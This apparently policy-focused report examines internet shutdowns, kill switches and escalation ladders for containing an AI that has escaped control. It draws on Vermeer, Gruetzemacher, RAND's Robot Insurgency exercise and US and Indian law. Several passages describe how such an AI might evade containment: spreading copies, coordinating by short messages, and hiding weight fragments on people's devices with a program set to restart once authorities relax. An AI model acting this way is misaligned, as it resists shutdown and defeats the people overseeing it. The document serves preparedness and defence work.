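Even a partial shutdown can slow the AI down. The table compares a fast fibre connection with a slow link that might survive, such as a crowded satellite connection. The sizes and speeds are illustrative.

| What has to cross the network | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
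| Weights of a small model | 20 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| A written instruction | 1 kilobyte | Almost instant | Almost instant |

A partial cut therefore works best against large models, which are probably also the most capable. If each copy of the large model did nothing but copy itself and always found a suitable machine, one copy could become more than 1,000 within a day over fibre, but would not have finished its first copy after a week over the slow link.

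Coordination between copies of an AI is much harder to prevent than further copying. Vermeer expects the loss of the main exchanges and cables to hinder both, but existing copies can direct one another with short messages. A surviving link far too slow to transfer a model can carry thousands of such messages a minute.

A regional cut has a similar timing problem. A country that closed its borders to internet traffic before any copy had arrived would keep its domestic network, and copies abroad would need a satellite link or some other gap to get in. Closing the borders a week later might achieve little, because the copies already inside could spread over the domestic network. Either way, hospitals and banks would lose any services hosted abroad. Russia has kept mobile data off in whole regions for months, which shows that governments can sustain such cuts, but it left most home connections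 running.

### Copies that keep running

A copy that fits on one machine can keep running after the internet is shut down, and could still use whatever that machine controls. On an office computer that might be a few documents, but in a factory it might be the production line. The copy could no longer receive instructions, hire people online or spread to machines outside its local network.

A complete shutdown would stop copies that run in pieces on computers in different places because the model is too big for any one machine, since the pieces have to exchange data constantly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes how such a model might prepare by storing pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the model when the authorities relax their measures. He concedes that a model running this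 way would be very slow.

Vermeer stresses that shutting down the internet by any of his three methods would at best contain an AI, and that someone would still have to remove it. Gruetzemacher goes further, warning that restoring connections before every copy is removed would bring back the original problem. He says the only sure methods are to leave the connections cut indefinitely or to replace the network and the computers, and he doubts that any government would choose either unless the damage were already close to existential.

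The operator normally chooses the duration *t* in the rule for weighing a cut. A shutdown meant to stop an AI that has spread lasts until somebody can show that no copy survives on any of billions of devices, and the cost keeps growing until then. It therefore makes little sense to order one without already having a plan for finding the copies.

Vermeer proposes a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue AI. He suggests releasing it before the shutdown, whereas Gruetzemacher thinks such programs would be more useful after containment. The order matters because the hunter needs the network to reach most of the rogue AI's copies, but the rogue AI can also keep spreading while the network is on. Governments might get around this by searching each area before reconnecting it, though people would have to carry the search program into each area by hand.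 Vermeer also warns that a hunter capable of defeating the rogue AI might itself escape control.

Special chips could help stop the disconnected copies. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If the chips had to renew their licences over the internet, cutting the internet would stop every copy running on them once the licences expired, along with everybody else's AI on those chips. The proposal depends on cooperation from every country with access to advanced chips, and it would not affect ordinary computers without the licensing hardware.

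### Whether the responders need the same network

Vermeer notes that after a shutdown, the people hunting for copies of the AI would have to coordinate without the internet. They would normally use it to share what they found, send out software repairs and ask foreign governments for help. Much telephone traffic now uses the same cables.

Responders might not be able to trust the internet even if it stayed on. Participants in a RAND exercise pointed out that an AI spread through the world's systems would probably have compromised telecommunications too, so responders would need a separate, secure way to talk. This takes time to build, so it has to be in place before the crisis. A government could also keep an allowlist of essential services running during a shutdown, though the list might have gaps, like Russia's.

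Vermeer says that an electromagnetic pulse attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to respond. The same test seems right for an internet shutdown. An AI that needs to keep copying itself would fail without a network, while one already in control of power stations might be hampered less than the people trying to reach those stations.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

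Before choosing any of these measures, officials would have to know that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND put this problem to 50 people in four sessions, starting in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts. The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

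In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles and similar attacks had occurred worldwide, but nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

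The participants' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help in shutting down the internet, so blaming the wrong attacker early on could rule out the right response later.

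They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They preferred targeted shutdowns to switching everything off, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Once they knew about the AI, all four groups wanted to attack it, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought by then an effective response might be nearly impossible.

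The exercise shows what informed people ask for under pressure, but cannot show whether those measures would work. RAND also wrote the scenario around an AI that had already escaped control and withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, which helps explain why attribution dominated the discussion. The Hugging Face breach offers some real-world evidence about attribution. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and could do so because it had the records. If OpenAI had lost its records or chosen to keep quiet, the uncertainty could have lasted much longer.

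### Graded plans

Several authors have proposed deciding the order of responses in advance. Gruetzemacher divides serious losses of control into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, such as trading programs reacting to one another faster than people can intervene, no system is trying to escape. In an adversarial case, an AI works against the people trying to stop it.

For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and are quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For an adversary he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. Both have three classes of severity:

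| Class | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency control of computing | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computing, an international response |
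| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage |

Vermeer's full internet shutdown would come near the top of Class 1. Gruetzemacher accepts that a complete shutdown is particularly difficult and relies on partial disruption instead, though he expects an AI would still spread to some extent. He also admits that the ladder has a large gap near the bottom, because Class 0 goes no further than disrupting a single data centre, and an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many.

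He suggests that governments should move up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. This rule is simple, but it ignores how well the measure works. If dividing the national network costs $100 billion and prevents 30% of the remaining harm, it is worthwhile only if the remaining harm would exceed $333 billion. Past damage matters only as evidence of future damage, and if the AI is still spreading, a government that waits for the damage to reach the threshold will act late.

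It may also be hard to tell accidents from adversaries in practice. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework, and experts still disagree about the incidents of 2026. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the Hugging Face breach was negligence rather than an AI going rogue, according to Business Standard. Amodei cited the same breach when he warned of a swarm.

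Gruetzemacher wants a circuit-breaker to disconnect by default if anything compromises it. This is sensible for a data centre, but on a national network it would let an attacker easily cause an internet blackout by tampering with the breaker. The San Francisco power cut showed how much disruption can follow when many machines switch to a cautious fallback at the same time.

Colgan and colleagues offer a more detailed ladder for a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous AI is running on hardware that someone can identify. It has six rungs:

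1. The developer detects and monitors the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel companies to cut the facility's network connections.
6. They cut its electricity.

The last two steps, blocking a building's network connections and cutting its power, may both fail. Blocking every network path means reaching many private companies, and one missed path can undo the work. Cutting power may fail because of on-site backup, which kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting power is unlikely to work at all against an AI that can move elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order.

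Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, would first try to deny a spreading AI what it needs. Strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance job sites would make it harder for the AI to rent computers, move money or hire people. They would also have friendly testers look for security holes beforehand, and run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with the AI. For copies on personal computers, their list of ideas for further research includes shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyber weapons. The identity checks are far cheaper than any of these and would also hinder human criminals, so governments could reasonably introduce them before an emergency.

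### What a day without the internet would cost

Vermeer lists what depends on the internet, including industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces, but he does not estimate the loss from a shutdown. Estimates for smaller shutdowns, such as Moscow's, often start from the digital economy's share of output.

The same method gives a rough figure for the United States. American output is about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, and the digital economy makes up around a tenth of it. If the entire digital economy stopped, the loss would be about $8 billion a day, eight times the official estimate for losing satellite navigation.

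This figure covers the sales of online shops, software firms, telephone companies and cloud providers. It leaves out losses from factories that cannot order parts, lorries without delivery instructions and shops that cannot take cards, because statisticians count their output in other sectors. If the shutdown stopped half the economy, the loss would be $41 billion a day. The figure also excludes deaths, such as those of patients whose treatment a hospital had to delay. Like the Moscow figure, though, it overstates the loss by counting delayed purchases as lost sales.

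A daily cost figure also becomes less reliable the longer the shutdown lasts, because losses accelerate once shops and hospitals run through their few days of stocks. Gruetzemacher expects that a disruption lasting days could cause severe shocks to supply chains or a complete breakdown. Restarting would add to the cost, perhaps as much as it seems to have done at Marks & Spencer.

The closest precedent is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The crashes stopped flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices, even though the internet kept working and engineers could use it to share the repair.

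Gruetzemacher therefore argues for spending on resilience, especially food supplies. Leaders who know that a shutdown would not starve anyone are more likely to order one when they need it, and an AI deciding whether to resist would have to take the threat more seriously. Unlike a kill switch, food stocks would be useful in many other disasters.

### Who could order it

In the United States the main law is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, quoted in Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024). It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. A separate clause lets him close "any facility or station for wire communication", which could include the cables that carry the internet. According to JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), he does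 not need Congress's approval, and the law does not define a war or an emergency in a way that would constrain him.

Brookings describes the conditions for wired networks as similar to those for radio, but The Lakewood Scoop, a local news site, quotes narrower wording that requires "a state or threat of war involving the United States". No court seems to have considered whether an AI with no country behind it could pose a threat of war. Phone masts and satellite terminals are radio equipment, so a president could probably close them more easily than fibre-optic cables. But a large model needs those radio links less than it needs the cables that serve data centres.

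Lawyers and officials disagree about how far the power goes. A Senate committee wrote in 2010 that it lets the president "shut a network down", as quoted in *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a bill summary from the office of Rep. Eshoo, a Californian congresswoman. West, in an article for Georgetown University's national security law journal, calls existing powers "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down parts of the internet during a massive cyberattack. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for compelled disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both". A president facing an imminent catastrophe would probably act first and defend the legality later, so the uncertainty matters most in a less severe emergency, when companies would have time to refuse and go to court.

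Newer proposals focus on AI companies instead of the network. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems quickly and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill has stalled, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The law would help while the developer still controls every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI is now on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

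India has clearer rules and much more practice. Regulations from 2024 let the top civil servant in the national home ministry, or in a state's home department, suspend telecommunications in a named area for up to 15 days during a public emergency or for public safety. The government has to publish the order and the reasons for it, and a committee reviews it within days. Russia, by contrast, bases its mobile shutdowns on a resolution that the public cannot read. Fifteen days might be far too short to track down every copy of an AI, though Indian officials could issue another order.

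None of these laws gives a government power over networks abroad. An American president could give orders to the nine root-server operators based in the United States, but would have to ask the governments of Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan to deal with the other three.
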